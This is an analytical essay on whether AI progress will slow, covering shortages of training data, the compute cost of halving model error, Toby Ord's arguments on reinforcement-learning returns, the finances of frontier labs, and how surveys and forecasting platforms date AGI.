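Ordinary web text is not yet scarce, but companies are short of difficult tasks whose results can be reliably checked, and of records of how skilled people do long pieces of work. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private text on social media and messaging apps could delay a shortage by about a year and a half, but much of it is idle chat, using it would violate people's privacy, and it is split among competing companies.

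Companies can get more tasks, unlike old web pages, by paying programmers, doctors or lawyers to write and mark them. AI companies have spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues expect that to reverse if data become the bottleneck. Competing countries and companies can therefore overcome part of the data limit by spending more, but they can't buy a reliable way to mark work when experts disagree about its quality.

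China has no clear advantage in pretraining data, since labs in both countries use largely the same web pages. Chinese text adds little to that supply. Qian points out that it makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and that large Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep outside companies from collecting their text.

The United States is ahead of China in the data that are now scarce. Qian describes China's post-training data industry as very early-stage by comparison, and Chinese laboratories still buy specialised data. But the American lead may not last long, because a follower can buy much of the same data later at a lower price, or distil a leader's models.

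China might do better if recordings of physical work become the scarce resource, because it has so many factories to record in. The size of this advantage depends on how many recordings a robot needs. V-JEPA 2 learned to move cups and boxes from less than 62 hours of recordings, which a laboratory in almost any country could collect, but a robot that repairs engines might need far more.

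## Diminishing returns and the cost of continued progress

Even with enough data, each improvement in a model takes more computing power than the one before. How long progress can stay steady depends on how fast the required computing power grows and who will pay for it.

### What it costs to halve a model's error

In the scaling law for pretraining, one part of the avoidable error comes from limited weights and the other from limited text. Halving the first part takes 2^(1/a) times as many weights, and halving the second takes 2^(1/b) times as much text, where a and b are the law's exponents for weights and text. Compute is proportional to weights multiplied by text, so halving both parts takes 2^(1/a + 1/b) times as much compute.

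| | Weights | Text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants (a = 0.34, b = 0.28) | 7.7 times | 12 times | about 90 times |
| Corrected constants (a = 0.3478, b = 0.3658) | 7.3 times | 6.7 times | about 49 times |

The correction by Besiroglu and colleagues nearly halves the estimated price, mostly because extra training text helps more than the original constants implied. Another doubt concerned how the original researchers counted each model's weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tries three ways and gets the same main results, including the rule of about 20 tokens per weight.

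Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and its error was 0.16 above the lowest possible. By the corrected formula, reducing that gap to 0.08 would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat more than the usual estimate for GPT-4. Reducing it to 0.04 would take about 1.4 × 10²⁷, nearly three times as much as Grok 4. Each doubling of compute removes about 12 percent of the remaining avoidable error.

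Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a far higher figure. He told 80,000 Hours that every halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he bases this on a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, in which error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05. Halving the error therefore means doubling compute 20 times, and 2²⁰ is about a million.

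Ord's figure of a million is far higher than 49, and overstates how hard it is to improve a model, because the 2020 law doesn't separate out the error that no amount of compute can remove. Using 49 times the compute could halve the avoidable 0.16 of Chinchilla's error, though no amount could halve the total of 1.97.

Ord's broader point still holds with the lower figure. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and he observes that in any other field people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. By the corrected formula, a 70-fold increase removes slightly more than half of the avoidable error. Users could easily tell GPT-4 from GPT-3, so halving that error matters a lot, but no company can keep multiplying its compute by 70.

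Better methods reduce the compute needed for progress. Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these amount to 12-fold annual growth in "effective compute", enough to halve the avoidable error about every 19 months. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at less than half the speed, with each halving taking about three and a half years. Ord argues that better methods have reduced the compute needed to reach every level of error, but have not changed how steeply it rises from one level to the next.

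### Ord on reinforcement learning

Companies have moved much of their compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning has even worse returns than pretraining.

Ord's evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high school students. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Since the reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, Ord estimates that going from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26 to 88 percent across o1 and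 o3 over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute it would take to match another jump between GPT generations. Each of those jumps took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Other researchers have estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would take 1,000,000 times more compute. This estimate is very sensitive to the slopes Ord read off the charts. If reinforcement learning needed only one and a half times as many tenfold increases, the figure would be about 30,000.

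The poor returns may be partly due to how little a model learns from each attempt. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, another of Ord's essays, a model can gain up to 16 bits of information from each token early in pretraining, and a few bits later on. In RL, a pass or fail mark gives it at most one bit for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. But one bit about whether a proof worked may help the model more than several bits about which synonym an author chose.

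Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had done so little of it. If it added 1 percent to the cost of training o1 and 10 percent to the cost of training o3, as Ord supposes for illustration, the tenfold increase would have raised the total cost by less than a tenth. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal spending on the two in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap increase at the other companies.

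If SemiAnalysis's projection is right, post-training takes up more than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, so the period of cheap gains should be over. Their models still improved a great deal in 2026. Either the companies paid more for those gains, or Ord was too pessimistic.

### What experiments on reinforcement learning found

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published the nearest thing to the scaling law that Patel told Amodei was missing. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour) training models on mathematics problems, and fitted this curve to the results:

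R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

*R* is the share of problems the model gets right after *C* GPU-hours of training, and *R₀* is its share at the start. *A* is the ceiling that *R* can approach with more training but not pass. *M* is the amount of training needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

In one of their comparisons *B* was about 2, which means a model has made a fifth of its possible gain when compute reaches half of *M*, and four-fifths when it reaches twice *M*. Most of the improvement therefore comes within a fourfold increase in compute, much faster than on Ord's line. But by ten times *M* the model has made 99 percent of its possible gain, so further training adds almost nothing.

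The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the model's later scores followed it closely. But they tested the model on problems from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve is weaker evidence of how well the skill carries over to other work.

The most important finding for Ord's argument is that the ceiling can move. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model overtook the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. A company that reaches a ceiling has ways to raise it, but two of them, larger models and longer answers, require more compute.

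Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses the same experiments to answer Ord. The best method that Khatri and colleagues tested had more than twice the slope of a common older one. If OpenAI doubled its slope, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, the same as for inference. Epoch AI acknowledges that the experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's training runs. It also notes that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the slopes from a few points.

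Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, that the curve gave reliable forecasts up to twice the compute in mathematics but more variable ones in coding and planning. They also compared models before and after reinforcement learning to see whether it teaches new ways to solve problems or makes a model favour ones it already had. After training, the average number of strategies a model used across 16 attempts at a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts, although the original might have produced it with more tries.

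When Cheng and colleagues gave the models 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem, the model trained with reinforcement learning often solved fewer problems than the original, even though it did better on a single attempt. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent over 1,024. Reinforcement learning can therefore sometimes extend what a model can do, and sometimes make it more consistent but less likely to find rare solutions. A company that mostly gets consistency will reach the limit of these gains sooner.

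### Expensive at first, then cheap

Ord also worries about the cost of using the models. Reinforcement learning helps partly by teaching a model to reason for longer. In one case he examined, the reasoning was about 30 times as long, and customers pay for the extra reasoning every time they use the model.

In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compared the hourly cost of AI agents and human engineers on software tasks. An agent's hourly cost was the price of running the model on a task divided by the hours a person would need for the same task. A human engineer cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which were near the limit of its ability. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, which were at the limit of its ability.

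At that limit, models also fail half the time. If each attempt at a two-hour task costs $240 and half the attempts succeed, a success costs $480 on average, compared with $240 for a person. This average assumes that a customer can tell which attempts worked and that a second try has the same chance as the first. Ord worked from only one METR chart, and he suspected that its prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. He considers his results moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising.

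After that, the price of any given ability falls quickly, by very roughly five to ten times a year according to Epoch AI. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27 percent of FrontierMath right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the bill fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Distillation accounts for some of these savings, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work.

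Both trends can hold at once, and together they imply a delay. If an agent costs ten times as much as a person when it first manages a task, and prices fall by a factor of five to ten each year, it matches the person's price in 12 to 17 months. If it starts at 100 times the human price, that takes two to three years. Ord is right that practical use will lag further behind METR's chart if the starting price keeps rising, but the lag grows much more slowly than the price.

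### Why small gains can matter a lot

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that a model's error is the wrong thing to measure. The value of a model depends on how long a task it can finish, and a small gain in accuracy can make that much longer. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it can do

H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to *s*. At 99 percent per step, a model has a 50 percent chance of getting through about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it gets through about 693. The gain is less than one percentage point per step, but the task is ten times as long.

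This is the optimistic reading of the arithmetic LeCun uses to argue that errors compound. Both readings depend on the assumptions that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task whose difficulty came almost entirely from its length. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns.

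The errors were not independent, because models, including larger ones, became more likely to make a mistake after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when the researchers filled the whole history with wrong answers. The formula is therefore too optimistic for models that answer immediately, and it may be too pessimistic for models that can detect and correct their errors.

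Reasoning models could also do many more steps in a single turn. When summing a long list with at least 80 percent accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini about one in 540. An ordinary test of single steps would have scored both above 99.8 percent and shown almost no difference.

This is a good reason not to judge progress by short tests, but returns still diminish. By the same formula, doubling the length of task a model can complete requires halving its error rate per step. If that rate fell with compute the way pretraining error does, each doubling would take 49 times the compute. METR's time horizon rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under that assumption, the increase would have taken about 900 times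 the compute in six months, which no company had. Most of the increase must have come from something other than larger pretraining runs, such as reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or models that recover from their mistakes.

The formula also implies that a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent success would have a horizon of only about ten minutes at 99 percent. That figure is very uncertain. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton which suggests that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of the 99 percent horizon differ from METR's by a factor of 20.

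### What the measured trends show

Neither of the main measures of progress shows a slowdown so far. On Epoch AI's index, the ECI, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the rate of improvement nearly doubled in 2024, to about 15 points a year. The rate from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, so 2026 was close to the trend.

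METR's time horizon, which was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, has grown faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. METR later corrected its model, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent, and estimates since then put the doubling time at about four months.

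The chart has reached the limit of METR's tasks. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours" and said measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all the tasks in a set, the results can't show whether the model's horizon is 20 hours or 200. Progress could have sped up or slowed since the spring of 2026 without the chart showing it.

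Neither measure accounts for cost. Ord predicted in the thread that METR's horizons might keep rising partly because companies were spending more on inference. METR runs each model until more computing stops improving its results, so its headline figures show what a model can do with almost no limit on spending.

### Who can keep paying

Rivalry matters because steady AI progress has needed inputs that multiply every year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, a 77 percent increase, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Four more years of 77 percent growth would bring the total to about $7 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of the American economy, so spending growth will almost certainly slow before then.

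Revenue has grown even faster than spending. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In late September 2026 Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters, also citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If the four big companies write off $725 billion of equipment over five years, the cost is $145 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. The comparison is loose, since much of the equipment serves other businesses and OpenAI and Anthropic have other costs. But each year's investment adds another five years of write-offs, so revenue has to keep growing to cover them.

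OpenAI has argued that more computing produces better models, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing. Its evidence was that computing and revenue had both tripled each year. Ord thinks causation mostly runs the other way, with revenue determining how much computing OpenAI can afford. He doubts that ten times the computing in one year would have brought in ten times the revenue. He also doubted that the trend would last, though the reported 2026 figures exceed it.

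Customers will keep paying only if the models earn them money. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37 percent.

Companies also can't buy unlimited chips and electricity at short notice. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled in the year to July 2026, according to Fortune, while training compute has tended to grow fourfold a year. Companies can fill some of the gap by using better chips, training for longer and devoting a larger share of their chips to training, but they can't keep lengthening training or raising that share forever.

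Epoch AI judged in a 2024 study that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The study found that electricity and chips were tighter limits than data. For chips, the main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor.

Epoch AI's later *AI in 2030* projects a thousandfold increase in compute, which would remove about 70 percent of the avoidable error, equivalent to about one and a half of the jumps between GPT generations. If methods also kept improving threefold a year for five years, they would add more than one further jump. So even if nothing interrupts the growth of compute, pretraining would deliver roughly three such jumps by 2030.

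A training run 1,000 times as large as Grok 4's would need more than 9 gigawatts of power, even if chips became ten times as efficient and the run lasted three times as long. Grok 4 trained on about 200,000 chips, which would draw about 280 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. The larger run would need about 33 times as much. In September 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts.

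A government that feared losing to a rival could pay for some of this. Matching the four companies' 2026 plans would cost another $725 billion, a sum comparable to the American military budget. If enough chips existed, the money would double the country's new computing capacity. One doubling removes about 12 percent of the avoidable error and, by IFP's figures, is worth about three months of lead over China. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, so the extra spending would keep it on trend for only that long, and the next doubling would cost twice as much.

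Competition also divides the resources it attracts. If four companies of equal size each train their own frontier model, pooling their chips would allow one training run four times as large, which equals a year of growth in training compute at the recent rate. Competition may still be worth the duplication, because separate companies try different methods and copy the ones that work. But rivalry between countries can add only a few more doublings of compute before growth slows, unless AI soon produces enough wealth or good enough methods to sustain more.

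### A slowdown from 2027, or research that speeds itself up

In February 2026 Ord expected a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought companies could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again. He also expected a large supply of new chips. After that, he thought, more computing would matter about half as much to progress as it had since 2020. He allowed that a new way to use compute could take over as the old ones weakened, much as a series of techniques sustained Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip).

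His prediction about 2026 may have been premature, since the ECI stayed on trend. But he expects benchmarks to understate the problem, because companies apply reinforcement learning only to tasks they care about and can check.

The best reason to expect no slowdown is that AI systems now help with AI research. If they find better methods faster, companies need less extra compute. Suppose compute grows only twofold a year instead of fourfold, while methods still improve threefold. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year instead of 12-fold, and progress slows by about 28 percent. If ECI points track effective compute, the ECI would rise roughly 11 points a year instead of 15. Methods would have to improve sixfold a year to make up the whole difference, which means research would have to go about 1.6 times as fast.

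Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that share of the work took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Methods would then improve about 4.4-fold a year, and the slowdown would shrink from 28 to about 12 percent. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still supervise the work it leads.

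Other evidence suggests that the effect is still modest. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but more than half of its successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security. Agents also did badly when Kirgis and colleagues gave them open-ended research questions. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Even when coding is faster, other steps such as decisions, reviews or tests seem to delay releases.

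Computing power is often the bottleneck in AI research. A new training method might work in a small experiment but fail in a large one, as Khatri and colleagues found with several reinforcement learning methods. Researchers therefore have to test promising ideas at scale, and if an AI system proposed ten times as many ideas, they would still need the chips to test them. A chip shortage would slow the search for better methods as well as the training runs.

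The ECI barely rose faster than its trend in 2026, which suggests that AI is not yet speeding up research a great deal. But AI's help may have come too late in the year to affect Astra, or it may already be making up for weaker returns elsewhere. Companies could settle this by publishing how much compute each new model needed to match the previous one.

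## How forecasters have assessed both claims

A forecast date for AGI depends on what the technology can do and on whether people choose to build it, so two forecasters can give the same date while disagreeing about both claims. For example, one might say 2040 because they think current methods could produce AGI by 2030 but expect governments to slow development for ten years. Another might say 2040 because they expect no restraint but think researchers still have to invent a new approach. Readers can learn about either claim from a forecast only if they know what the forecasters were asked and what they had to assume.

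### Whether current methods are enough

The most quoted survey result against scaling comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its survey, 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. A panel of 24 researchers, chaired by AAAI president Francesca Rossi, surveyed 475 AI researchers as part of its work from summer 2024 to spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025).

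Fewer than 475 people may have answered the question on scaling, because respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to comment on. AAAI (2025) says that 31 percent of respondents, or about 147 people, answered the questions on robots and other AI systems with bodies. The percentages in its ethics chapter, such as 58.75 and 49.38, fit about 160 respondents. If 160 people answered the scaling question, the margin of error would be about 7 points, which would still leave a clear majority sceptical. But people who chose to comment on AGI may not think like those who skipped it.

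The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. It covers more than language models, and respondents could have disagreed about whether it included reinforcement learning or long reasoning. OpenAI's first reasoning models were only months old at the time. Someone who read the phrase as pretraining alone could have answered "unlikely" and still expected scaling to succeed with additions. Hinton could have given that answer because he thought networks might need fast weights, although he still wanted researchers to go "pretty much all in".

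More than 60 percent of respondents also expected human-like reasoning to need a large contribution from symbolic methods, which is close to Marcus's view, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. TechSpot presented the survey alongside a claim that the performance of the best models had plateaued. The later rise in the ECI contradicts that claim, but it is consistent with the respondents' doubts about AGI, because a model can improve a great deal without becoming AGI.

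A more recent survey seems to show less scepticism. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. About 52 percent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19 percent said current methods are enough, and 26 percent said they might be.

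The difference between the AAAI and Cybernews results does not show that researchers have changed their minds. Someone who gives current methods a 30 percent chance would have answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey but could have answered "might be enough" in the Cybernews one. If everyone who answered "might be enough" thought that way, 79 percent of the Cybernews respondents would count as sceptics by AAAI's measure, slightly more than AAAI found. The Cybernews sample is also small, and some of its answers are hard to reconcile. About 23 respondents said AGI already exists, but only about 20 said current methods are enough to build it.

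Neither question mentions images, sound or video, so neither tests whether multimodal training is better than training on text. AAAI came closer when it asked about embodiment, which means that an AI system has a body and acts in a real environment. Three-quarters of those who answered agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Their agreement is unsurprising, since about three-quarters also considered the topic at least somewhat relevant to their own work. The chapter's reasoning supports Hinton's point about picking objects up and turning them over more than his hopes for YouTube. It argues that a system can't learn how to act just by watching video, and that acting lets it test its beliefs about cause and effect. It also finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to building robots with human-level abilities.

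### When researchers expect human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys on when AI will match people. It published the fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

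AI Impacts asks about two milestones in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what employers have adopted. The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, gave each milestone a 50 percent chance of being reached.

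| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap should not exist, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. It may be partly due to the order of the questions, since respondents answer questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, before the one about all occupations. Someone who has just pictured a robot performing surgery may think full automation is further off than someone considering "tasks" in the abstract.

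Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the answers also need processing before they yield a date. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose one researcher gives a 50 percent chance by 2032 and 90 percent by 2035, while another gives 5 percent by 2035 and 50 percent by 2080. Averaging their 50 percent dates gives 2056. Averaging their probabilities gives 47.5 percent in 2035, so the combined 50 percent date comes soon after that. The two methods produce dates about 20 years apart from the same answers.

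AI Impacts mostly sets aside the possibility of restraint. Its 2022 summary, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, says its forecast dates are conditional on human scientific activity continuing "without major negative disruption". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, states a similar condition. A world war would clearly be a disruption, but it is less clear whether an agreed slowdown would be, so some respondents may have allowed for a slowdown and others not.

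The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel whose forecasts are more compatible with a slowdown. It asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific, measurable predictions and later checks their accuracy, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from April and May. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events.

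The median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, which forecasters considered 80 percent likely. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50 percent only some years later. The remaining 20 percent could include a lasting ban, a technical dead end or a war, but the published figures don't break it down by cause.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit them, were much earlier. On 26 July 2026, the median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first requires a single system to pass a kind of Turing test, do well on school mathematics and language puzzles, and learn an old video game. The second also requires it to pass as human in a two-hour conversation that includes images and sound, and to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car.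 A government pause would delay both milestones, so forecasters who want a good score have to allow for one, but the median doesn't show how much delay they assumed.

Forecasters who expect the same future can give dates decades apart because they use different definitions. A forecaster might expect AI to do nearly all desk work competently in 2031, outperform excellent professionals at it in 2040, do ordinary physical jobs in 2055, and take over the last occupation, perhaps a surgical speciality, in 2090. This person's answer would be 2031 in a survey that counts competent desk work as AGI, 2040 under FRI's definition, and 2090 in a survey about all occupations.

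### What a shortage of computing would do to the dates

Surveys rarely show how a forecast would change if the inputs to AI grew more slowly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) do this by predicting METR's time horizon from the growth of compute. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in methods. They also assume that companies find these improvements by running experiments, which require compute too.

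From 2019 to 2025 both compute and the horizon grew at steady rates. Under these assumptions, that implies

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

where growth is the rate of exponential increase. Compute that grows twofold a year instead of fourfold has half the growth rate, so a horizon that used to double every seven months would double every 14. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours has to double almost four times to reach a working month of about 167 hours. That would take about 27 months at the old rate and 53 months at the slower one.

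Whitfill and colleagues assume that better methods depend entirely on compute. Under that assumption, progress slows by half, compared with 28 percent in the earlier calculation for the same fall in compute growth.

The researchers checked part of the theory by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods, so differences between them come mostly from compute. A single slope relating compute to horizon explained about 91 percent of the variation in horizon, and 95 percent after the researchers corrected for how efficiently each model used its compute. However, the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

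They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. A model that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for the more reliable model because more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth slows.

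The forecast excludes the possibility that AI speeds up AI research without more hardware. It also started from a seven-month doubling time. Later estimates are about four months, which suggests that the dates should be earlier, with or without a compute slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues model the effect of scarce compute, not of a deliberate slowdown. But a treaty that capped compute would have the same effect in their formula as a shortage, and their online tool lets users enter any path for compute. Someone who knew the terms of a proposed cap could therefore estimate the delay it would cause, though not the chance that governments would agree to it.

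The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is much less specific. It says progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically. For example, shortages of data or energy could slow progress, while AI that accelerates AI research could speed it up. The range reasonably summarizes expert disagreement, but it is so wide that almost nothing that happens by 2030 could prove it wrong.

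### *AI 2027* and the return of an early date

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI automates programming early in 2027, then speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. The leading American company and the US government repeatedly decide to keep going because they fear China. They race on in one ending and slow down in the other, so the scenario illustrates the claim about competition but does not predict which choice people will make.

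When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measures it could quantify had been roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that pace, a milestone that the scenario placed 24 months away would take about 37 months. In December 2025 the group also released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI in research before that point.

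By November 2026 Kokotajlo had changed his mind again. He wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress is far faster than before.

The most influential new evidence was a METR report of 5 November, based on 11 weeks that four METR researchers spent at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, and that help from AI models was the main cause. If the whole frontier had sped up that much, the ECI should have risen by about 30 points a year, but it has stayed close to its trend of about 15. Both findings could be right if the acceleration was recent,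 was mostly confined to Anthropic, or had not yet reached released models.

Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report as commercially sensitive. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones said the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, though very worried, agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence. According to the article, most people in the AI safety community still expect the most extreme risks to be years away, not months.

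AI Futures' forecasts are conditional on AI progressing about as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates are estimates of when things would happen without a deliberate slowdown. If governments agreed to limits in 2027 and no intelligence explosion followed, that would neither confirm nor refute the forecast.

### Who has been right so far

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In a 2022 FRI tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. FRI said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress. According to Portfolio, that median expert expects much less progress than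 the heads of the leading AI companies, and the public expected less than the experts in 71 percent of forecasts.

AI Impacts' respondents have moved their dates earlier in every survey. Their date for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 by 2024. A good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year has reason to move it now. Four surveys of partly different people are limited evidence, but the pattern suggests that researchers were slow to take account of AI progress. The 2024 answers also predate the model releases of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people think today.

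Optimism about speed has a mixed record too. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but it was far closer than forecasters who thought a mathematics gold medal almost impossible. An 80,000 Hours review of expert forecasts found that the Metaculus median for the first general AI system fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to 2031 by the end of 2024. By July 2026 the median had moved later, to October 2032, although models had improved a great deal. Forecasters may have expected even faster progress, or may have decided that the robotics part of the question would take longer than the conversation part. The participants may also have changed.

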